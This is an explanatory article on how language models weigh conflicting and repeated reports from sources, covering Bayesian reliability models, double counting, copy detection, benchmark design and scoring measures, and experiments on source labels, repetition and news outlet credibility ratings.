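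The simulated Olsson readers dealt better with liars when they were given the claim's true base rate, but they nearly ignored what the source told them when that rate was close to 0 or 1. A tester can therefore reasonably expect trust to fall from 0.5 to 0.17 when a prompt states all the numbers. When the prompt also gives a checked record of the source's past claims, that record is a better guide than the reader's surprise.

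The order of reports creates another problem. If the source in the worked case says "yes" and later "no" to the same question, it can't be reliable in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, so the claim's probability should return to 0.10. A reader who updates both beliefs after each report and then forgets how they are connected gets 0.19 instead, or 0.15 if the "no" comes first. Merdes and colleagues consider this dependence on order hard to defend, so a tester should calculate the correct answer from all the reports together.

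### A second reading from the same source

Bovens and Hartmann also compare a second "yes" from the same source with one from a new source. In the worked case, a "yes" from a new source raises the claim's probability to 0.50, while a second "yes" from the same source raises it only to about 0.36. The repeated "yes" still helps because a guesser would say "yes" twice only a quarter of the time.

Two reports from one source can support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two sources. Bovens and Hartmann give an example in which each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument says "yes" at random 20% of the time. The instruments test for an effect that occurs in 90% of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 10% if it is false. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive reading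 from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. The single instrument does better because an unreliable one would rarely say "yes" twice in a row, so two positive readings are strong evidence that it isn't guessing.

This result assumes that an unreliable source makes a new guess each time. A faulty sensor might, but a person asked the same question twice will usually repeat the first answer. The second answer then adds no evidence, so the probability of the claim in the worked case should stay at 0.25.

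### The effective number of sources

For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much related sources are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors are correlated. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, are equally large on average and have the same correlation *c* between every pair, then *k* sources are worth

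*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures its typical squared error. Averaging *k* independent estimates divides the variance by *k*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*k* − 1)*c*, because errors that point the same way don't cancel.

*k* sources are worth *k* independent ones if their correlation *c* is 0, and only one if *c* is 1. Between these extremes, their value stays below 1/*c*, however many sources the reader adds. At a correlation of 0.3, three sources are worth 1.875 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and any number is worth less than 3.34. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

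*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows where such a correlation can come from. When several people read the same thermometer, each makes a small reading error, and these errors average out as more people read it. But if the thermometer is two degrees too high, more readings won't correct that. The correlation *c* is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the thermometer. The ceiling is lower still if the readers tend to make the same reading mistakes, which Bara considers likely when they are AI agents built on one language model.

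### Exact answers for related yes-or-no reports

The formula applies to numerical estimates, while many questions that people ask language models have yes-or-no answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a generator of small invented worlds in which related reports have an exact value. It makes each world in four steps:

1. It sets a hidden state to 1 or 0. The prior probability of a 1 is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and the prompt states it.
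2. It gives each of two sources a private reading of the state. The readings are independent of each other given the state, and each has the same chance of being right.
3. It produces three reports from each source. Each report states the source's reading, but has a fixed chance of being flipped to the opposite value.
4. It shows the language model all six reports, which source each came from, and the chances used in steps 2 and 3. The model has to estimate the probability that the state is 1.

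An error in a source's reading affects all three of its reports, while a flip affects only one. Shao and colleagues raise the rate of one kind of error while lowering the other, so that each report stays 65% reliable and only the dependence changes. Dependence here means the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are correct.

The table covers the case where all three reports from one source agree. It expresses their combined weight as the number of independent, 65% reliable reports that would count as much. The last column gives the belief a reader would reach from an even prior with no other evidence.

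| Dependence | Chance that the reading is right | Chance of a flip | Worth of the second report | Worth of the third report | Worth of all three | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

The row for 0.3 shows how the calculation works. If the source's reading is 1, all three reports will state 1 with probability 0.801³, or about 0.514. If the reading is 0, they will all state 1 only if all three are flipped, which has a probability of about 0.008. The reading is right 74.9% of the time, so the chance of three 1s is 0.749 × 0.514 + 0.251 × 0.008 ≈ 0.387 if the state is 1, and 0.251 × 0.514 + 0.749 × 0.008 ≈ 0.135 if it is 0. The likelihood ratio is about 2.87, which turns even odds into a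 belief of 0.74. One report alone has a ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.857, and 1.857 to the power of 1.702 is also about 2.87, so the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones.

More reports can at best reveal the source's reading, so belief can never pass 0.749 at this level of dependence, and three reports already bring it close to that limit. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 1.875 instead of 1.702 at a dependence of 0.3, and 1.364 instead of 1.274 at 0.6. The formula is a fair approximation for yes-or-no reports, but a tester who used it as the answer key would slightly overvalue agreement.

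### When "count each source once" is right

Developers who build on language models often guard against double counting by telling the model to count each source once. The table shows that this is exact only when dependence is 1. At any lower level, the second and third reports add some information. At a dependence of 0, a model that follows the instruction will give 0.65 when the right answer is 0.86. Three reports that share a source label can have a dependence of 0, for example when one laboratory runs three tests whose errors are unrelated.

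The instruction also fails when a source's reports disagree. Whenever dependence is below 1, two reports of 1 and one report of 0 together count exactly as much as a single report of 1, because the 0 cancels one of the 1s. Shao and colleagues' version of the instruction uses only the earliest report from each source, which will be the 0 a third of the time.

Suppose dependence is 0.3 and the prior is even. One source states 1 three times, and the other states 0 twice and 1 once. The exact posterior probability of 1 is 0.61. A reader who counts all six reports as independent gets 0.78. A reader who uses only each source's first report gets 0.50 if the second source's first report was 0, and 0.78 if it was 1.

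Before questioning any language model, Shao and colleagues scored each rule by the average squared gap between its answers and the exact probabilities, so lower scores are better.

| Dependence | Count every report | Count each source's first report | Count each source's majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
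| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, using only first reports is worse than counting every report in full. Taking each source's majority answer as one report is much better, since it errs only when all three of the source's reports agree. Whether the instruction helps a language model also depends on what the model does without it. Two of the four commercial models that Shao and colleagues tested already gave nearly exact answers.

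### Inferring copying from the reports themselves

The generator's prompts state how the reports are related, but ordinary documents rarely do. Bara proves that no rule can always determine how two reports are related from what they say and how reliable they are. Suppose two sources, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes" to a question with even prior odds. The probability of "yes" should be 0.70 if the second copied the first, and about 0.845 if they are independent. Any single answer will be off by at least 0.07 in one of the two cases. A reader who thought copying and independence equally likely before seeing the answers should say 0.75, but needs a reason from outside the reports for that prior estimate. A test with one correct answer must therefore give the language model some information about where the reports came from.

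Readers can judge a second report better when the same sources report on many questions. Manuscript editors have a rule that shared errors suggest copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this rule into a statistical test for websites and databases.

Suppose that each source is right 80% of the time when it works alone, that every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Comparing two sources on one question then changes the odds that one copied the other as follows:

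| Entries | Probability if independent | Probability if one copied | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | about 400 |
| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Assume there is initially a 10% chance that one of two sources copied the other. If they share four true answers and differ on a fifth, that probability falls to about 4%. If one of the four shared answers is false, it instead rises to about 94%.

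The reader has to know which answers are false to find the copiers, but working out which answers are false also depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues solve both problems together with an iterative algorithm. It estimates which sources are related, reduces the votes of likely copiers, picks the answers with the most remaining votes, and uses those answers to improve the first estimate. It has to account for copying from the start, because otherwise a widely copied error wins the first vote and then looks like a true answer that the sources share.

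They illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five. The third is right about two, the fourth copies it exactly, and the fifth copies it with one change. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The algorithm at first puts the probability that the first two sources are related at 0.87, because they agree on three entries. Once it has provisionally identified those entries as true, the probability drops to 0.18, while the probabilities for the three sources that share errors stay above 0.9. When related sources' votes count for less, the vote gives the right employer for four of the scientists. To get the fifth right, the algorithm also has to estimate each source's accuracy and give more accurate sources more weight.

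In *Data Fusion* (2015), Dong and colleagues applied the method to author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops. Majority voting gave the correct list for 71% of the 100 books they checked against the covers. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, allowing for accuracy as well raised it to 87%, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement raised it to 89%. The shops that others copied most were not especially trustworthy, since a vote among the top ten was right only 58% of the time.

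The method has limits that also apply to a language model reading search results. As with manuscripts, a common mistake, such as naming a scientist's previous employer, is weak evidence of copying. In the calculation above, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400 when there are 100 possible wrong answers, but by only about 20 when there are 5. The method also needs sources that overlap on many questions. Ten articles about a single event may have only a few details in common, and if the reader can't tell whether a shared detail is true, agreement on it multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.45.

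## How a test is built and scored

Testers have to choose what to vary between prompts, what to hold fixed, what kind of answer to request and how to score the answers. Knowing the correct probability doesn't help if the prompts differ in several ways at once, or if a model's reply doesn't show how strongly it favours an answer.

### Changing one feature at a time

A matched pair isolates the effect of a feature only if the two versions differ in nothing else. To test whether models discount hearsay, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) introduces the same sentence either as "something else you learned" or with the words "Someone said that". Any difference in how far the model's probability moves must come from the introduction. But the second introduction both adds a speaker and removes the assurance that the sentence is true, so the pair can't show which of these changes matters.

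Testing for copying takes more versions, and Zhang and colleagues use four. The first has one message, and the second repeats it. In the third, a second messenger carries the same observer's record, and in the fourth, the second messenger carries a separate observer's record. The last two versions have the same number of messages and messengers, so if the model responds differently to them, the extra observation is the cause. A tester who compared only the first and last versions could mistake a response to more text for a response to more evidence.

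Adding text to a prompt can change a model's answers even when the text is irrelevant. When Zhang and colleagues added a summary of the evidence to their prompts, they also tested irrelevant text of about the same length. In two of the three models, the irrelevant text alone more than halved the effect of the order of the reports. Without this control, they would have credited the whole improvement to the summary.

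### Invented people, places and outlets

Invented subjects keep prior knowledge out of a test, but the tester has to check that the model understands them as intended. Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and made copies with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. They presented the two versions as tables so that neither was better written. They named their invented newspapers by putting fictional towns into common American newspaper titles, and they excluded invented people whose names had a Wikipedia page.

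They then checked whether the models recognised a name such as "Hearthview District Daily Sun" as a newspaper. All 13 identified the type of source at least 98% of the time. When no source was named, the models chose the altered details about half the time, so these were about as plausible as the originals.

A model can also fail because it can't read the evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a series of risk measurements and a written summary that point to opposite forecasts. For comparison, it also tests each model with only the source that points to the correct forecast. If a model succeeds with that source alone but fails with both, it has trouble choosing between them.

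### Order and separate conversations

Models often favour the first or the last document. Testers therefore show every conflict in both orders and average the results. They also swap the letters assigned to the answers, in case the model favours the letter A, and count answers by their content.

The effect of paragraph order is harder to isolate when the evidence has dates, because a later paragraph may look like newer information. Zhang and colleagues give every report an explicit time and vary the order of the paragraphs separately. A report of an event at 08:00 is then older than a record from 10:00, even if it comes later in the prompt.

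Jhang asks for the probabilities before and after a new piece of information in separate conversations, as testers do with recognition and final judgement.

Recognition questions also need cases with no difference to find. Zhang and colleagues let models answer that two records are equal or that the prompt gives too little information. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked unequal records correctly about 99% of the time but never recognised equal ones. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a similar problem in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, where six models reviewed statistical claims and all of them criticised every claim, including the valid ones. They therefore count a flaw as recognised only if the model names that specific flaw.

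### Choosing the form of the answer

A forced choice between two answers is easy to score, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence, and the model has to choose even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models rarely used it, although the prompt gave them too little information to settle the conflict. The tester has to decide in advance when abstaining is correct. Abstaining is reasonable when two equally good sources disagree, but overcautious when one source has a much better record and the question asks only which answer has better support.

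Evaluators also have to report unusable replies. Zhang and colleagues got usable pairs of answers from the small model Qwen3.5-4B in only 139 of 300 scenarios. In those, swapping the sources' records changed its choices by 8.6 percentage points. The figure for all 300 could be anywhere from −41.7 to 49.3 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

Token probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change a model's choice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the tester can read the probabilities of A and B directly. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that such readings are repeatable, but that multiplying the probabilities of several tokens penalises longer answers. Single-letter answers avoid that problem, but the tester needs access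 to the model's token probabilities, and a reading taken at the start of the reply doesn't reflect any step-by-step reasoning the model does afterwards.

A tester can instead ask the model to state a probability, which works without special access and lets the model reason first. But stated probabilities tend to cluster near 0% and 100%. If a model already states 100%, further supporting evidence can't raise its answer, so the tester can't tell whether that evidence had any effect. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced extreme answers in all 15 set-ups, but in most of them it also reduced the measured response to new information.

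Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a model's token probabilities or its stated probabilities are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the comparison is made, even for the same answers.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether a model's stated probability matches its other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well, and the stated probability measured it fairly well. Both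 results were weaker for less capable models, so a tester should ask those models for decisions as well as probabilities.

Free answers are closest to ordinary use, but they have to be classified. Pradhan and Goley used a second model to judge whether the first model's written reasoning expressed doubt about a suspicious statistic. They replaced the sources' names with random labels so that job titles wouldn't influence the second model.

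### Four measures

Schuster and colleagues' source preference is the change in a model's answer when the prompt names the sources:

source preference = *P*(A, with sources named) − *P*(A, without sources)

*P*(A) is the token probability of answer A divided by the combined token probabilities of A and B. Suppose a model tends to choose the claim in the first table. Without sources, it gives claim A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second. When the prompt attributes A to a government agency and B to a social media user, these probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.50. The increases are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average, 0.15, is the source preference. A tester who used only the first order and no baseline would see 0.80 and mistake the effect of position for an effect of the agency.

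Equal shifts in probability don't always mean equal influence. Moving from 0.50 to 0.70 multiplies the odds by about 2.3, while moving from 0.95 to 0.98 multiplies them by about 2.6. The second change reflects slightly stronger evidence but adds only 0.03 to the score, so the tester should also compare odds when a model is already confident without sources.

Zhang and colleagues' history-swap effect, the 60-point difference in the binder example, uses choices instead of token probabilities:

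history-swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has the better record

The result is a net figure, so an effect of 10 percentage points could mean that 10 of 100 scenarios changed in the expected direction and the rest stayed the same, or that 30 changed in the expected direction and 20 in the opposite one. The tester should report how many scenarios changed in each direction.

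Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index is for numerical estimates. They adapted it from research on how people take advice:

index = (estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal claim − consensus)

The focal claim comes from the source under test, and the consensus is the average of the other sources. An index of 0 means the model gave the consensus figure, and 1 means it gave the focal source's figure. In one case, a model estimated the percentage of customers that a company keeps. The other sources put it at about 82, the focal source, an analyst, claimed 49, and the model answered 52 to 55. At the midpoint of that range, 53.5, the index is (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = −28.5 ÷ −33, or about 0.86.

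There were four sources, so a plain average would have given the analyst an index of 0.25. If the sources' errors were independent and the model had no other information, the best estimate would weight each source by its precision (1 divided by the variance of its errors). An index of 0.86 would then be right only if the analyst was 19 times as precise as each of the others.

The index becomes unstable when the focal claim is close to the consensus. Raising the estimate by one point changes the index by 0.03 when the gap between them is 33 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. The gap shrinks when other sources agree with the focal source, because they move the consensus towards its claim. Pradhan and Goley therefore draw their conclusions from comparisons in which the same number of sources agree. They also ask models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate,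 to check that estimates weren't moving towards a number simply because it was precise.

None of these three measures includes a correct answer. Shao and colleagues add one with the paired gain, which compares a model's answers to the same questions with and without an instruction:

paired gain = average of [(ordinary answer − exact probability)² − (instructed answer − exact probability)²]

A positive gain means the instruction brought the answers closer to the exact probability. In the earlier example of two sources with three reports each, the exact probability was 0.61, while counting every report gave 0.78 and using only first reports could give 0.50. If an instruction to use only first reports moves a model from 0.78 to 0.50, the squared error falls from 0.0289 to 0.0121, a gain of 0.0168. If the model had already answered 0.61, following the same instruction would raise the squared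 error from 0 to 0.0121, a loss of 0.0121. A tester who checked only whether the model obeyed would count both cases as successes.

### An illustrative test family

The following family of prompts is only an illustration. A ferry called the *Orlen* left this morning from Pier 2 or Pier 5, and nothing favours either pier except three reports. Tova reports seeing it leave from Pier 2, while Ruben and Mila each report seeing it leave from Pier 5. The prompt states that Tova is right 80% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, whichever pier is correct, and that their errors are unrelated. All three messages have the same timestamp.

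Tova's report multiplies the odds of Pier 2 by 4, and each of the other two reports divides them by 1.5. The odds are therefore 4 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.78:1, which is a probability of 64%. The tester then changes one feature at a time.

| Change to the original prompt | Correct probability of Pier 2 | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | – |
| Tova and Ruben swap records | 20% | Down |
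| Mila didn't see the ferry and is repeating Ruben's report | 73% | Up |
| The prompt no longer states how Mila or Ruben learned the pier, or whether their errors are related | Usually between 64% and 73% | Up slightly |
| The messages appear in a different order | 64% | No change |
| A trusted camera recording shows the ferry leaving from Pier 5 | Near 0% | Down |

Removing the provenance leaves a range of possible answers, as in Bara's example of two agreeing sources. Suppose the reader considers copying and separate observation equally likely before seeing that Ruben and Mila agree. If the ferry left from Pier 2, the probability that both would name Pier 5 is 0.16 if they observed separately and 0.40 if one copied the other, an average of 0.28. If it left from Pier 5, those probabilities are 0.36 and 0.60, an average of 0.48. Multiplying Tova's odds of 4:1 by 0.28 ÷ 0.48 gives about 2.33:1,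 or 70% for Pier 2.

Pier 2 is the better answer whether or not Mila is repeating Ruben, so the repetition would have no visible effect if the tester recorded only the model's choice. To make it change the correct choice, the tester could set Tova's accuracy at 75% and the others' at 70%. The probability of Pier 2 would then be 36% with three separate observations and 56% if Mila was repeating Ruben.

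The tester would use the camera recording to check that the model can follow decisive evidence, and would also ask, in new conversations, who has the better record and whether Mila saw the ferry. The tester would replace any removed sentence with a neutral one of similar length. Other families would use different names and subjects, and in half of them the better source would support the second answer, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first.

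Answers within a family are related, so the tester shouldn't count them as independent results. Zhang and colleagues calculate their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random, keeping each scenario's answers together.

### What counts as the right answer

The ferry question has a correct answer because the prompt states how reliable each witness is. Real outlets don't come with such figures, and people disagree about how to rank them. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A test that marked models down for trusting an individual over a newspaper would penalise that judgement. To avoid relying on a ranking, a tester can state the reliabilities in the prompt, use questions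 with verified outcomes, or measure only how much the model's answers change with the source.

A test that states each source's reliability has exact answers, but it may mostly measure arithmetic. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and described the dependence between reports only in words. Two models that had come within 0.001 of the exact probability on all 998 questions when given the error rates now did so on 319 and 435. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the exact answers used numbers that the models no longer had. But a high score with the numbers supplied shows little about whether a model would notice a sign of unreliability, such as a website being a day old. A test that instead lists a source's earlier claims and whether each was correct requires more judgement, because the model has to estimate the reliability itself.

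Another shortcut is to make the reliable source right every time, as Carletti and colleagues do. A model can then get a perfect score by rejecting any source with a warning sign. They mark a written summary as unreliable by stating that its observations were incomplete or corrupted, and they mark measurements as unreliable by blanking out half of the 16 readings. The remaining readings may still show a clear trend, so it isn't obvious that a careful reader should prefer the summary.

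A tester who has verified outcomes can score real questions without knowing the exact probability. The tester replaces the exact probability in the paired gain formula with 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the paired gain example, the expected squared error is about 0.267 for the answer of 0.78 and 0.250 for 0.50, so the difference is again about 0.017. Individual outcomes add chance variation, so the tester needs more questions to measure the gain as precisely. The model must also not have learned the outcomes in training.

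If neither reliabilities nor outcomes are available, a tester can still measure sensitivity. People labelled whether each of Jhang's sentences makes a hypothesis more or less likely, but there is no agreed figure for how much, so a model's answer can be wrong only in direction. Zhang and colleagues ask which answer "is better supported by the supplied evidence" and give most of these questions no official correct answer, so they warn against treating greater sensitivity as better judgement.

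*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish good judgement from being easy to persuade. The tester pairs the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, and insufficient evidence to decide. The tester labels which source should prevail in each case and reports both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer. For example, a model that changed its answer for 90 of 100 verified updates and 85 of 100 false ones would be easy to persuade, but the first figure alone would make it look discerning.

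## Experiments that change the source label

A simple way to test how a model weighs sources is to keep two conflicting claims fixed and change only the names attached to them. Schuster and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The experiment used 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and other entities. In one prompt, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and a table without a source gives it as 14 August 1987. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, named private individuals, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

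### A ranking of source types

Every model favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, each model ranked the four source types consistently, so a model that favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government agencies over individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues combined the 13 rankings with a voting method, which put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last.

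Replacing the answer letters with numbers, rewording the instruction, or removing its mention of sources did not change the combined ranking. The rankings of individual models were less stable. Only 8 of the 13 models kept exactly the same order when the instruction no longer mentioned sources.

All the models also leaned towards more popular sources, favouring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared.

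Demographic labels had only weak effects in Schuster's study. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025) found much more demographic bias. It compared five models with human participants over 43,200 simulated decisions, and the models' biases were stronger and more systematic than the people's. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Schuster's study, models chose between two dates or two professions. In the other study, they decided how to treat the person described, and a label may affect that decision even if it hardly affects which fact a model accepts.

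### Stated and actual preferences

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting facts. They made 15 comparisons, such as newspaper against individual or older against younger person, with each of the 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 of them, the model said it preferred the same source it had favored when choosing between facts, and the stated preference was stronger. In 38, or about one in five, it said it preferred the other source. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to accept facts from younger people over older ones, but rated the older people as more credible when asked.

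The reversals mostly occurred where a model's choices had been unusual, and the models agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their choices. A tester who relied on direct questions would therefore overestimate how similarly the models behave in use. The prompts didn't establish that older people were more accurate, so the reversals don't show which preference is better.

### Separating a majority from repetition

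Two social media users who agree might be better evidence than one, but a second user usually also adds a second block of text. To separate the effect of the extra user from that of the extra text, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against social media claims presented in four ways. The results table gives the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with a single table from a single user.

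| | One social media user | Two social media users |
|---|---|---|
| One table | – | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables | 30.04 | 33.90 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to favouring its claim over the agency's, even when both copies named the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still favoured the agency's claim. Repeating the text moved the models by 28 to 30 points, while adding a user moved them by only 4 to 6. These differences are approximate because the figures average the size of each change and ignore its direction.

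A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so it should not change the models' responses. The correct effect of a second user is less clear, because the prompt doesn't state whether the two users learned the fact separately. But two users provide the same evidence whether there is one table or two, so the responses should be the same in both cases. They differed by about 28 points, which is an error regardless of how reliable agencies are relative to social media users.

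Most models preferred a table with a source to one without when each appeared once, but favoured the unattributed table when it appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, which suggests that the source labels partly counteracted it. Psychologists have found a similar tendency, called the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. The repeated tables were identical, whereas copies on the web are often reworded, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to paraphrased copies.

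Schuster and colleagues then added an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not be influenced by simple repetition. This instruction reduced the effect in most cases but rarely restored the original ranking. Among the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, it did so only for the largest Llama model.

The instruction may have failed partly because it asked for several steps of analysis, while the test format made the models reply with a single letter and no written reasoning. A model that reasons at length might notice that two tables carry the same username. The models were also small compared with current commercial assistants, so the 30-point effect shouldn't be taken as an estimate for those systems. The forced choice seems to matter less, since 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking of source types when they could also answer that the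 question had no answer.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They left the first copy unchanged as a "teacher" and trained the second as a "student". The teacher saw a prompt with two conflicting tables, while the student saw the same prompt with one table repeated. Training then adjusted the student so that its answer probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. To keep its other preferences intact, the student also had to match the teacher on prompts without repetition. The quantity that training minimised was

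loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The teacher's probabilities always come from the prompt without repetition. A short final stage used only the first part of the loss, to restore preferences that the earlier training had weakened.

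The training prompts covered 12 entities and used only newspapers and individuals as sources. The test prompts covered the other 361 entities and used only government agencies and social media users, so the student couldn't succeed by remembering names. The researchers also instructed it to consider credibility. The results below are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Test | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Preference for the agency before | Preference for the agency after |
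|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Agency against social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first test and 78.3% in the second. The student kept about 72.5% of the original preference for an agency over no source, and its preference for an agency over a social media user grew.

The method makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, so it would preserve a bad ranking as well as a good one. It could also make a model too reluctant to treat agreement as evidence. The test prompts never stated that two users had observed something separately, so the results don't show whether the student would still give a second witness proper weight. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicate documents before they reach the model would have worked just as well in this experiment. They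 add that duplicates are harder to identify in real search results, and that discarding them without considering their sources could be a mistake.

### Ratings of real news outlets

When a source is a real outlet, a model can also draw on what it learned about the outlet in training. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, since updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The models rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if they didn't know it. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings with a combined set of expert ratings.

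On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters put the sites in the same order.) Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. Asking several chatbots about a website may therefore provide little corroboration. If the expert ratings are correct, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.72 between the models' errors. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, nine models would then provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. This is a rough estimate, since the experts also make mistakes and the formula assumes normally distributed errors.

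Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is the better response when a model has only an unfamiliar address, but a search assistant that has already retrieved the page still has to decide how much weight to give it.

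*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025; preprint title *Decoding AI Judgment*) examined whether models judge an outlet by its content. Six models classified 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable based on their homepages. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also classified as unreliable about a third of the outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable.

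The researchers then removed the homepages and gave the models only the web addresses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore didn't need to see the homepages to achieve most of their original scores. An established outlet's reputation is legitimate evidence, but a model can't use it to judge a site like The Daily, which didn't exist when the model was trained.

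Both studies found a political bias. Seven of Yang and Menczer's nine models rated left-leaning American outlets more favourably than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts. In Loru and colleagues' study, the models classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that legitimate right-leaning journalism shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites, and that the models overgeneralise from this overlap.

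Some of this disagreement could come from the experts. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process images respond to news brands, compares its models with Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. It treats a match only as agreement with one professional standard, because the service's ratings are contested and centred on English-language media. Ordinary readers would be a worse standard. Loru and colleagues had 50 non-experts assess Italian-language outlets, and the non-experts' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

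Models' explanations for their ratings sometimes show that they judged a source by its category. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that rated the Witney Gazette's website as medium credibility because it appeared to be a local news site with a narrow scope, and the Bluegrass Institute's as low because it appeared to be a think tank with an ideological bias. Media Bias/Fact Check rates both highly. The model also rated gooddaytemple.com as low because it had no information about the site. This matched the expert rating, but the model treated an unknown source as a bad one, and the Admiralty Code distinguishes between the two.

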